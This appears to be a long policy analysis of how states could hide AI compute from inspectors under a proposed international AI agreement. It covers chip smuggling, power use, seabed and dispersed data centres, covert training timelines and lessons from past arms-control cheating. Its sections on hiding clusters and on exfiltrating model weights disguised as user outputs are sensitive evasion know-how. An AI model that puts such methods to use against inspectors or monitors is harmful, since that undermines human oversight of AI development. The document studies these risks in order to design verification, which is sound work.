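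Export controls also depend on one government and its partners, and CNAS argues that their enforcement capacity has not kept up with the smuggling, whereas an agreement could put inspectors at the plants and the declared data centres with both countries' consent. The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, so the Chinese government would have to collect them from companies that want them for their own work before it could use them for one hidden project. MIRI's draft would let owners keep running existing models on monitored chips, which would give those companies a reason to declare their chips.

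Other differences favour a government. Dealers need customers, so they advertise and talk to reporters, and much of what outsiders know about the trade comes from this. A state project could buy without advertising, and could tell customs officers and the police not to investigate. It could also use front companies, which can handle very large orders. According to the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, the front company in the Supermicro case bought more servers than it could store or use, and most of them went on to China through brokers.

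Inspections have not always stopped chip smuggling. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the House science committee in written testimony in 2025 that participants in eight smuggling networks had shown journalists evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million each. He also cited a December 2024 investigation that found smugglers had deceived inspectors when they had notice of an inspection. Nvidia sent people to check the installation of one broker's $120 million order because it was so large, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those diverted to China. These were occasional visits to customers by people with little power to search, but they still suggest that treaty inspectors should arrive with little warning and check each chip's identity against the records as well as counting the chips.

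Counting chips partly worked in the Megaspeed case. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Chip tracking is supposed to reveal such gaps. But the inventory could not show where the other 50,000 had gone, or whether all of them had left the company's control. Late detection would also be a problem under an agreement. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments, which helps estimate the total, but by then the buyers already have the chips.

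Past smuggling would also make a future inventory less reliable, because inspectors would not know how many chips China should have. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips alone is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than twice MIRI's highest estimate of how many would stay hidden. If Chinese officials declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, inspectors could not tell from these estimates whether that was all of them or only a quarter.

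Investigators can also overlook chips that were bought legally. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls on advanced chips. That is only about 3,300 H100-equivalents, and newspapers found out about them. But investigators who looked only at AI developers would have missed them, because High-Flyer was a financial company.

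The smuggling record gives more reason to doubt the lower ends of the two forecasts than the upper ends. Private traders working against weak enforcement moved at least a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents in about two years. A government with a year's notice could probably put aside tens of thousands, so MIRI's 10,000 looks too low. The smuggling record doesn't show whether a government could put aside a million and keep them running unnoticed, because the smugglers never had to do that.

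### How much electricity the chips would use

An H100 chip by itself draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts. The rest of the server raises this to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips and 650 megawatts for 500,000. Network switches and cooling add to that. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total for 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts.

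Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200, which Nvidia introduced in 2024, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Including its share of the server's power, a B200 draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table's power figures leave out cooling and large network switches.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power if the chips are H100s | Power if the chips are B200s |
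|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 7 MW |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 72 MW |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 360 MW |
| 1.5 million | 1,950 MW | 1,080 MW |

The first row is MIRI's lowest guess, and the last is Plan A's median before detection. Running 1.5 million H100s would take the output of about two large nuclear reactors. It would also require heavy power lines and substations, and produce a lot of waste heat. A government would have to put a project of that size next to a major source of electricity or explain the demand for power. In Plan A's example, the Chinese project is under a hydroelectric dam.

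National electricity statistics would not reveal even a big project. China uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts. A project drawing 650 megawatts would account for about 0.06 per cent of that. Investigators would need records from individual substations, or images of the equipment that carries the power and removes the heat.

The date of the agreement also affects how much computing power a government could hide. If inspectors successfully monitored the chip plants from the first day, a hidden project could not obtain chips made later, so its electricity use per operation would stay the same. A government that diverted chips in 2029 would start with more efficient ones than a government that did so in 2026, and could therefore hide more computing power with the same electricity demand.

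### Data centres on the seabed

A government might also put a large site where inspectors and satellites would have trouble seeing it. One suggestion is the seabed, where companies have already put small data centres in sealed steel capsules cooled by seawater. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could use such capsules for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether others would notice. In a desk study, they compared published details of existing capsules with the needs of a large training cluster, then assessed each method of detection.

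Existing underwater data centres are much smaller. Microsoft's best-known capsule spent two years off Orkney, in Scotland, with 864 servers and a 240-kilowatt power supply. Reaching 150 megawatts would take about 625 such capsules. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centres, and its newest site, which is only partly submerged, was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

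Power and cooling would not prevent a government from building a larger underwater data centre. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and cold water removes heat more cheaply than cooling equipment on land. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers in Microsoft's underwater capsule failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, probably because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen instead of air and nobody was inside to knock cables loose.

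Training is much harder to run this way than ordinary computing, because thousands of chips have to work together and a fault in one connection can interrupt all of them. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug, clean or replace a part. Crews would have to raise a seabed capsule to do this, unless it had enough spare connections to route around every fault. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could manage this, at great cost and with long delays, and would do so only if it valued secrecy over efficiency.

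Outsiders would have difficulty detecting such a site once it was running. A thermal camera on a satellite can detect heat only at the surface of the sea. A cluster that gave off 150 megawatts would warm about 37 cubic metres of seawater by one degree every second, and currents would soon mix that water into a much larger volume. Thermal detection is unlikely except in shallow, calm water, according to the study. Underwater microphones would work slightly better, but analysts might not be able to tell what was making the noise.

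Cameras and radar satellites are more useful, especially while the site is being built or repaired. Radar can make images at night and through cloud. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the few shipyards that can make large pressure-resistant hulls are well known. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables that a large site needs. Commercial cable ships broadcast their positions, so analysts can track them. A fleet that spent months installing hundreds of capsules in one place would be conspicuous.

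Timing matters because if a government finished the work before signing an agreement, inspectors would have to look for it in old satellite images and shipping records instead of watching it happen. The study still rates the seabed as a less likely hiding place than an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry. Technicians could walk into either of those, so neither has the seabed's maintenance problem.

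### Spreading the work over many sites

A government could make its computing power harder to find by dividing it among many small sites. A single site with 500,000 H100s would draw 650 megawatts. If the chips were divided equally among 50 sites, each site would draw 13 megawatts. With 500 sites, each would draw 1.3 megawatts, no more than many ordinary commercial buildings. Satellite analysts who investigated every building with that much power would have far more candidates to consider, and nearly all of them would be false alarms.

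Communication between sites used to limit how far a project could be divided. In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, often every few seconds, which requires very fast links over short distances. Researchers have since developed methods that let each group of chips work alone for longer before the groups combine their results. These methods need much less traffic between sites, though they can waste some of the computing power. They are one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

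Dispersal also creates more chances of discovery, because each site needs equipment, maintenance and people who know at least part of the secret. Suppose that one large site would have a 60 per cent chance of being discovered in a year. Fifty small sites, each with an independent chance of discovery, would be more likely than the large site to stay completely hidden only if the chance for each was below about 1.8 per cent. At 1 per cent each, the chance that inspectors find at least one is about 39 per cent, and at 3 per cent it is about 78 per cent.

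In practice the chances would not be independent. The same officials would probably run all the sites and order from the same suppliers, so a single informant might expose most of the sites. If that didn't happen, finding one site would prove that the government was cheating but remove only 2 per cent of its chips. Other governments would have to find the rest if they wanted to stop the project rather than just punish the cheating.

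Very small groups of chips would be practically invisible from outside. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave groups no more powerful than 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as 17 average American homes. To hide 500,000 H100s this way, a government would need 31,250 groups. Coordinating that many would be a huge undertaking that tens of thousands of people might notice, and training across them would be very inefficient. Hiding only a few thousand chips would be much easier.

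Spreading chips across many sites does not hide a gap in the chip records. If a country should have 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors can find only 1.5 million, the missing 500,000 are equally suspicious whether they are in one building or 50. This is the strongest argument for tracking chips from the factory, but tracking works only where the expected total is reliable, and smuggling has made China's total uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents.

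If chips and algorithms keep improving, a government will also need fewer hidden chips for hiding them to be worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten expects that training which now needs a city-sized data centre may one day need only a university department's hardware. At that point a deal between governments that don't trust each other would be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A is meant to be finished before then, and its supporters think they have a few decades at most.

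## What a hidden AI project could achieve before it was found

The AI Futures Project argues that a government would gain little from the chips it hid. In Plan A's story, China has 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, while the world stock is 200 million. About half of that stock is used for AI research and development, according to a member of the AI Futures Project, so the legal researchers have roughly 200 times as much computing power as the hidden ones.

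Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that a government that hid 1.5 per cent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate other states. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a related estimate that a covert project has less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough, and on that view cheating would not be worth trying.

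### Why one year's work might take ten

In the scenario, the deal takes full effect in 2030, and the hidden project reaches superintelligence in about 2044. Companies racing without a deal would get there in about 2031. Another reader found it hard to believe that the hidden project would need more than ten years to do a year's work, especially when Plan A makes nearly all AI research public. The reply was that computing power is a key driver of progress and the hidden project would have far less of it.

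A rough calculation shows how that could be right. The AI Futures Project estimates that once AI systems are doing the research, ten times as much computing power makes AI progress about five times faster. A team member has said that a hidden project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If ten times less computing power also makes progress five times slower, a year's work for a leading laboratory would take the hidden project about 11 years. The group's own model is much more complex but gives a similar answer.

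The answer depends heavily on the fivefold rule, which nobody has been able to test. The same work would take about five years if ten times the computing power made progress only three times faster, or if the fivefold rule held and the government had hidden three times as many chips.

The estimate also assumes that the hidden project gets no more chips after the deal begins, learns little of use from legal laboratories, and cannot use the best legal models for its research without monitors noticing. It also assumes that the deal starts before AI systems are doing most AI research.

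### What 500,000 chips can compute

A small share of the world's chips can still do a great deal of work. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, 500,000 H100s running for a year would perform:

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The hidden project could do about twelve times that much computation every year. The table applies the same assumptions to other amounts of hidden computing power. Its last column uses the 10²⁴ FLOP limit from Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

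| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to match Grok 4's training | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 5 months | 7 hours |
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 29 days | 83 minutes |
| 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 10 days | 28 minutes |

These times are optimistic for a cheating government because they assume that every chip works on a single training run, which would be difficult if the chips were spread across many small sites. Developers also use much of their computing power for experiments and failed runs. A model like Grok 4 would be very old by 2029, so a government that trained one in secret would gain little if everyone else had better models by then.

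*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A, claims that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects. Plan A relies on this difference in pace. Legal computing power keeps growing under the plan, so a fixed number of hidden chips becomes less important each year.

Under a halt, the legal projects stop, so a hidden one can overtake them. Even 10,000 hidden chips, the bottom of MIRI's range, could complete a run at the draft's limit in three days. A member of the Plan A team says a covert project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but after ten years of a full shutdown it might be only a few years from automating AI research, with nobody else close. A halt that also restricts research, as MIRI proposes, would at least give the hidden project fewer new ideas to copy.

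A long halt would also leave other governments unsure what a hidden project could do. MIRI discusses having international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as they think a cheat might have. Its progress would give them an idea of how worried to be. MIRI is undecided, since the shadow project might create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Published algorithms and stolen models

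A hidden project could use discoveries made by others. Under Plan A, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a joint body called the Consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out that a government breaking the deal could use all the banned techniques almost immediately.

The AI Futures Project proposes getting most progress from adding chips instead of improving algorithms, because chips, unlike algorithms, don't leak. Some improvements, such as huge collections of training tasks, are also hard to copy from a paper. Davidson suggests that legal developers could favour algorithms that work only at large scale, and design their software so closely around their own chips that it would run very inefficiently on anyone else's.

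Stealing a finished model would save even more time, because the thief would get a trained model without needing the chips to train it. Astral Codex Ten says that Plan A's data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and that guards would search people for storage devices. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits, which would take about 25 years to copy at 10,000 bits per second.

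But a data centre serving a million users at once, and sending each of them 50 characters of text per second, would send out 400 million bits per second. A thief who could disguise the model as answers to users could smuggle it out in under six hours. Slow connections could therefore protect a research site, but a site that serves the public would also need monitors to check what it was sending.

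### Doing more with the same chips

The faster algorithms improve, the more a hidden project could do with the same chips. The threefold annual gain mentioned earlier, which Scher and Thiergart also use, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They found that the computation needed for a given capability halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to an annual improvement of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an annual gain of about 2.5-fold.

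Over five years, the slowest rate in the interval gives a 20-fold improvement and the fastest about 4,000-fold. At threefold a year, the improvement is about 240-fold, so 500,000 hidden chips could do what would have taken 120 million with the original methods.

Comparisons of individual models are a poor guide to how quickly AI training becomes more efficient. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. The difference arose because the two companies had made different choices, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a naive analysis would treat it as a fivefold improvement every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. On these figures, 500,000 hidden H100s could match the computation used to train GPT-5 in about six days.

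The usual estimates may also be too high for a project that cannot add chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to developers switching from an older kind of neural network to the transformer and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save proportionally more computation in larger training runs.

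The 88 per cent is a share of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain were 1,000-fold, these two changes would account for about 440-fold and everything else for 2.3-fold. The computation used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have come from using existing ideas at larger scale.

A supporter of Plan A argued in the online discussion, apparently from this kind of evidence, that small laboratories were unlikely to make a breakthrough without huge amounts of computing power. The evidence is less reassuring about governments, because a hidden project with half a million H100s would have far more than any developer used to train a model in those years, and could benefit from methods that work best at large scale. The finding also relies on extrapolation, and the next important method may not depend on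 scale in the same way as past ones.

Nobody knows how far efficiency can improve. *GATE* assumes a maximum further gain of 100,000-fold from 2025, which would take about ten and a half years if efficiency tripled each year. The human brain is one reason to expect a lot of room for improvement. *GATE* cites an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life, whereas one median estimate of the computation needed to train AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP.

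If somebody found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, 500,000 H100s could, by this measure, do 30 years of human learning in 83 minutes. Limits on chips would then be of little use. A member of the Plan A team replies that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. This argument is reasonable for the next few years, but weaker for an agreement that has to last for decades.

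### Experiments small enough to hide

The hidden project could also try to invent better algorithms itself. MIRI's claim that about two thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that developers had used in training two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then used the papers that introduced these innovations to estimate the total computation and hardware each one's experiments required.

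He concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A limit of eight H100s, or of the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

Barnett could estimate hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 15 or 16 of those used no more than 16 H100s. Nine of the other 13 used at least 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about four months. Their developers probably had larger clusters, so the share of all 36 innovations that used no more than 16 H100s is likely to be below two thirds. The two-thirds figure is more reliable for total computation, since 24 of the 36 innovations used less than 10²² FLOP. But nine of those 24 used almost no computation because they were mostly faster ways of doing the same calculations, and their developers still tested four of them on clusters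 much larger than 16 H100s.

Barnett also notes that the true computing requirements may be higher. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, early exploration and much of the later work to confirm that an idea still helps in a large model. Secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have needed more computing power. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The study covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and doesn't measure how useful each innovation was.

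Computing requirements for innovations have also been rising. Among innovations that used significant computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and innovations that use significant computation would typically need about 10²⁴ FLOP.

These caveats matter for a rule meant to stop a small team with 16 chips, but they matter little for a government with 500,000. Even at the 2028 level, the government could run 500 experiments at once, each using 1,000 H100s for about a month. A shortage of good ideas or trusted researchers might limit its progress before a shortage of chips did.

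### AI researchers and a late start

AI systems that could do the research would ease the shortage of people. Suppose, for illustration, that one automated researcher needed ten H100s. A government with 500,000 chips could run 10,000 automated researchers on 100,000 of them and use the rest for experiments. Those 10,000 researchers would be about twice the technical staff of the top AI companies. Scher and Thiergart warn that automated research could make algorithms improve even faster than they do now, which would quickly reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

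More researchers would not speed up everything. One reader of the Forethought post argues that today's models can produce ideas much faster than people but learn difficult new skills slowly, because developers have to retrain them. If half of a research project's time went on work that AI could do 100 times faster, and the other half took as long as before, the project would go only about twice as fast.

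An agreement that started late would make automated research a more immediate problem. A member of the Plan A team says hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI systems have automated coding, and that starting before that point would be better. By the earlier shortcut, if a leading laboratory were three months from its goal when the deal began, instead of a year, a hidden project working at one eleventh of the laboratory's speed would need less than three years to finish.

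### The longer it takes, the likelier discovery becomes

A slow project gives inspectors more time to find it. If their chance of discovering it stays constant at a rate of r per year, the chance that they find it within T years is:

1 − e^(−rT)

At an invented detection rate of 0.3 a year, or about 2.5 per cent a month, investigators would find a two-year project before it finished 45 per cent of the time and a ten-year project 95 per cent of the time. The difference is larger if other governments need a year to respond, because investigators must then find the project at least a year before it finishes. The chance of that is 26 per cent for the two-year project and 93 per cent for the ten-year one.

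Plan A's low estimate of a cheat's chances therefore depends on the hidden project being slow. If a ten-year project had a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden, the discovery rate would be about 0.23 a year. At that rate, a three-year project would have a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden.

The detection rate probably wouldn't be constant. A government is easiest to catch while it is diverting chips, building sites and connecting them to power. Once the work is running, there may be less to see, but inspectors might also get better tools. The AI Futures Project expects lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks to make governments very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. If relations between the countries worsened, inspectors might lose access, and the rate would fall.

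Some governments would also be better at hiding projects than others. If inspectors don't know how skilled a government is, a project that has stayed hidden for years is more likely to belong to a skilled one, and so less likely to be found in the following year. The table compares a constant detection rate with three other invented patterns.

| Pattern of discovery | Found within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
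|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 0.3 a year | 45% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.6 in the first year, then 0.1 | 50% | 63% | 78% |
| 0.1 for five years, then 0.5 | 18% | 39% | 95% |
| Half of projects at 0.55, half at 0.05 | 38% | 58% | 69% |

Better detection tools that arrive after five years make a ten-year project as likely to be found as it is under the constant rate, but they don't help find a project that finishes in two years. In the last row, nearly a third of projects stay hidden for ten years, and almost all of these belong to the skilled half.

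A cheating government might also settle for less than a decisive lead. The reader who quoted the 10 per cent estimate argued that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China might join the deal and run a hidden project even if the project would probably fail. The slowdown would apply to Chinese companies too, but a country that is behind may lose less from it. A hidden project would also be insurance against the deal ending early. A member of the Plan A team estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by 2040, several times the chance that a hidden project succeeds.

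### Chips that governments could redirect if the deal collapsed

Davidson's main objection concerns the stockpile of chips, or "dry tinder", that such a collapse would release. He calculates from the AI Futures Project's own figures that total computing power would rise about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A government that left the deal could use its share for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

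He applies the rule that ten times the computing power makes such an explosion five times faster. The explosion would be 25 times faster than without the extra chips if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A year's progress would take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

One reader replied that research needs more than computing power, and that some steps have to happen in order. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, 50 experiments take almost a year, however many chips are available. So the 600-fold figure is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast. But even a much smaller speed-up could leave other governments weeks instead of months to respond.

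Davidson doubts that rivals could carry out Plan A's threat against a cheat's chips quickly enough, even if they were willing. Confirming a violation might take several days, and in that time the cheat could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere and prepare to defend its data centres.

If the deal collapsed, the rivals would also be in different positions from where they began. In the scenario, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8 per cent. By 2040, their shares are 35 and 20 per cent, and both have access to the same published algorithms. Davidson thinks this would give China a much better chance of winning a renewed race.

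He suggests that governments could do the reverse of Plan A by banning new chips and letting software improve slowly, so that there would be no growing stockpile to redirect. But a hidden project would be harder to outgrow. If it kept 500,000 chips while the legal stock of 200 million grew 10,000-fold, its share would fall from one chip in 400 to one in 4 million. If the legal stock were frozen, its share would not fall, and it could copy many of the software improvements. Legal models might also be harder to keep safe, because developers would have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning people could not read.

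Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable chips they had already built.

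## What inspectors found and missed in earlier treaties

The detection rates in the last section were invented, because nobody has yet had to search for a hidden AI project. But governments have hidden weapons programmes before, and four cases suggest how long such secrets last and how they come out. The Soviet Union hid biological weapons while bound by a treaty that had no inspectors. Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors who checked only the sites it had declared, and later could not convince its enemies that it had given up its weapons. North Korea gave inspectors a false account of its plutonium. The fourth case is South Africa, which accurately reported its uranium to inspectors.

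### The Soviet Union's biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Britain's draft had also banned weapons research and included a means of verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013). A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

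The Soviet government was preparing to expand its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971, around the time the United States was closing its own programme. Soviet scientists would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with five main weapons institutes and about 40 other facilities. The defence and agriculture ministries also ran their own sites.

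The Soviet Union ran by far the largest biological weapons programme of any country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, claims in *Biohazard* that the programme stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax, though the Maryland slides reject his account of long-range missiles armed with germs. Western governments knew little of this until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, defected to Britain. The Federation says he described a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

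Each institute had two cover stories. People in the nearby town heard that it did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Staff with a little more access heard that it developed defences against germs, which the convention allows. Only a few were cleared to know that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. One former Biopreparat scientist scoffed at the idea that the rest had not guessed. Soviet officials also deceived one another, and the University of Maryland slides name only four people, including Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew everything in 1990.

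This record is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. Biopreparat employed between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens, and about 17 years passed before one of them became a major defector. With 1,500 experts, that is one defection in 25,500 person-years, or a chance of about 0.004 per cent per person per year. At that rate, the earlier example of a project with 500 staff would have about a 2 per cent chance of exposure within a year, instead of 92 per cent, and only an 18 per cent chance within ten years. A rate based on one defector is very uncertain, and Soviet scientists could rarely travel abroad or send anything out of the country unobserved. Even so, fear may reduce informing by much more than the factor of ten considered earlier.

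### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, ten years before Pasechnik defected, anthrax from the programme killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city closed to foreigners. That October, a small émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident. According to the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, American analysts then rechecked satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and refused to let investigators visit.

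The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he doubted the agency's explanation. As late as 1989, he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He had reason to be wary. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators including Meselson found that accusation unsubstantiated.

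Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him lead a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team mapped where the victims had been, compared the map with wind records, and found that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. People who had been involved in the programme said that workers had failed to replace a filter on an anthrax production line.

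Even this did not settle whether the site had broken the treaty. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, which could have come from permitted defensive research, but American weapons veterans thought it must have been pounds. Meanwhile, the Soviet government had moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. Other governments had good grounds for suspicion within a year of the outbreak, but it took them 13 years to get an admission, and the programme grew during that time.

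American and British officials confronted Moscow privately in May 1990, after debriefing Pasechnik, and visited some sites in 1991, where their hosts lied about what the visitors were seeing. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted to the offensive programme in February 1992, and that September Russia promised access to its military laboratories as well. Its negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures first, and on visiting American military laboratories overseas. The arrangement had collapsed by 1996, and the main military laboratories remain closed to outsiders. Zilinskas adds that the official records are still classified and that later Russian officials have denied there was ever an offensive programme.

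The University of Maryland slides conclude that, without verification, a state could cheat on a major arms treaty for 18 years. They also describe how the United States failed to convince the Soviet Union that it really had stopped. It destroyed its stocks and invited Soviet ministers to see its converted laboratories, but the ministers were dismissive, and Soviet military scientists kept hearing that the Americans were cheating. Zilinskas thinks the general in charge of the Soviet programme probably argued that the United States had only moved its work into private companies and universities. Chinese or American officials could easily make the same argument about a rival's AI laboratories.

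### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq was subject to inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out on civilian nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, a state declares its nuclear facilities and the material in them, and inspectors confirm that none of the material is missing. They measure and count it, seal containers and install cameras.

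During the 1980s, Iraq kept its declared nuclear material in order while it built a programme to enrich uranium, which it kept secret for most of a decade. Some of the work took place in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says that Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons this way, and that outsiders discovered how close only because a US-led coalition defeated it in the 1991 Gulf War.

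The negotiators of the standard agreement had left this gap partly because they assumed intelligence agencies would notice and report any secret plant. They also thought most states would find one too hard to build, and that governments would not accept inspectors with wide search powers.

After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Information from a defector helped them look for enrichment equipment, and in June 1991 they photographed it leaving a military base on lorries while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. That September, inspectors found documents describing Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days because they refused to return the papers.

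Inspectors took longer to find Iraq's biological weapons, and purchase records played a large part in the discovery. The records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and Iraq could not account for much of the supply. It admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over many more documents. Auditors would be using the same method as the inspectors if they asked a country to account for missing AI chips.

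### Why inspectors could not clear Iraq in 2003

By then most of the weapons no longer existed. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in the summer of 1991 without keeping good records. It had hoped to avoid admitting what it had owned, but as a result it could not show that the weapons were gone.

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 with the right to enter any site. They made more than 700 visits and found no active programme. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. An American-led survey group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and that its nuclear weapons programme had ended in 1991. Most of Iraq's weapons had also been gone since about 1991.

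Iraq's success at hiding things in the 1980s made the later inspections less convincing. An official who was 80 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons, and who thought inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding them, should have become only 29 per cent sure after the inspectors found nothing. But if the official remembered Iraq's earlier concealment and put the inspectors' chance at 50 per cent, he or she should still have been 67 per cent sure. Some leaders may have wanted a war for other reasons, in which case no inspection result would have satisfied them.

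### How samples contradicted North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its first declaration, it said that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged reactor fuel, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium, and half of it decays in 14.3 years. When a plant separates plutonium from used fuel it leaves the americium behind, so the americium in a sample must have formed since then. The share that has decayed after t years is:

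1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

About 5 per cent of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 after one year, 9 per cent after two and 14 per cent after three, so laboratories can use the ratio of the two to estimate when plutonium was separated. If North Korea had separated only one batch, in 1990, all of that plutonium should have had the same age. The laboratories found several ages, which pointed to separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea could not have prevented this by cleaning up, because the test needs only a few microscopic particles.

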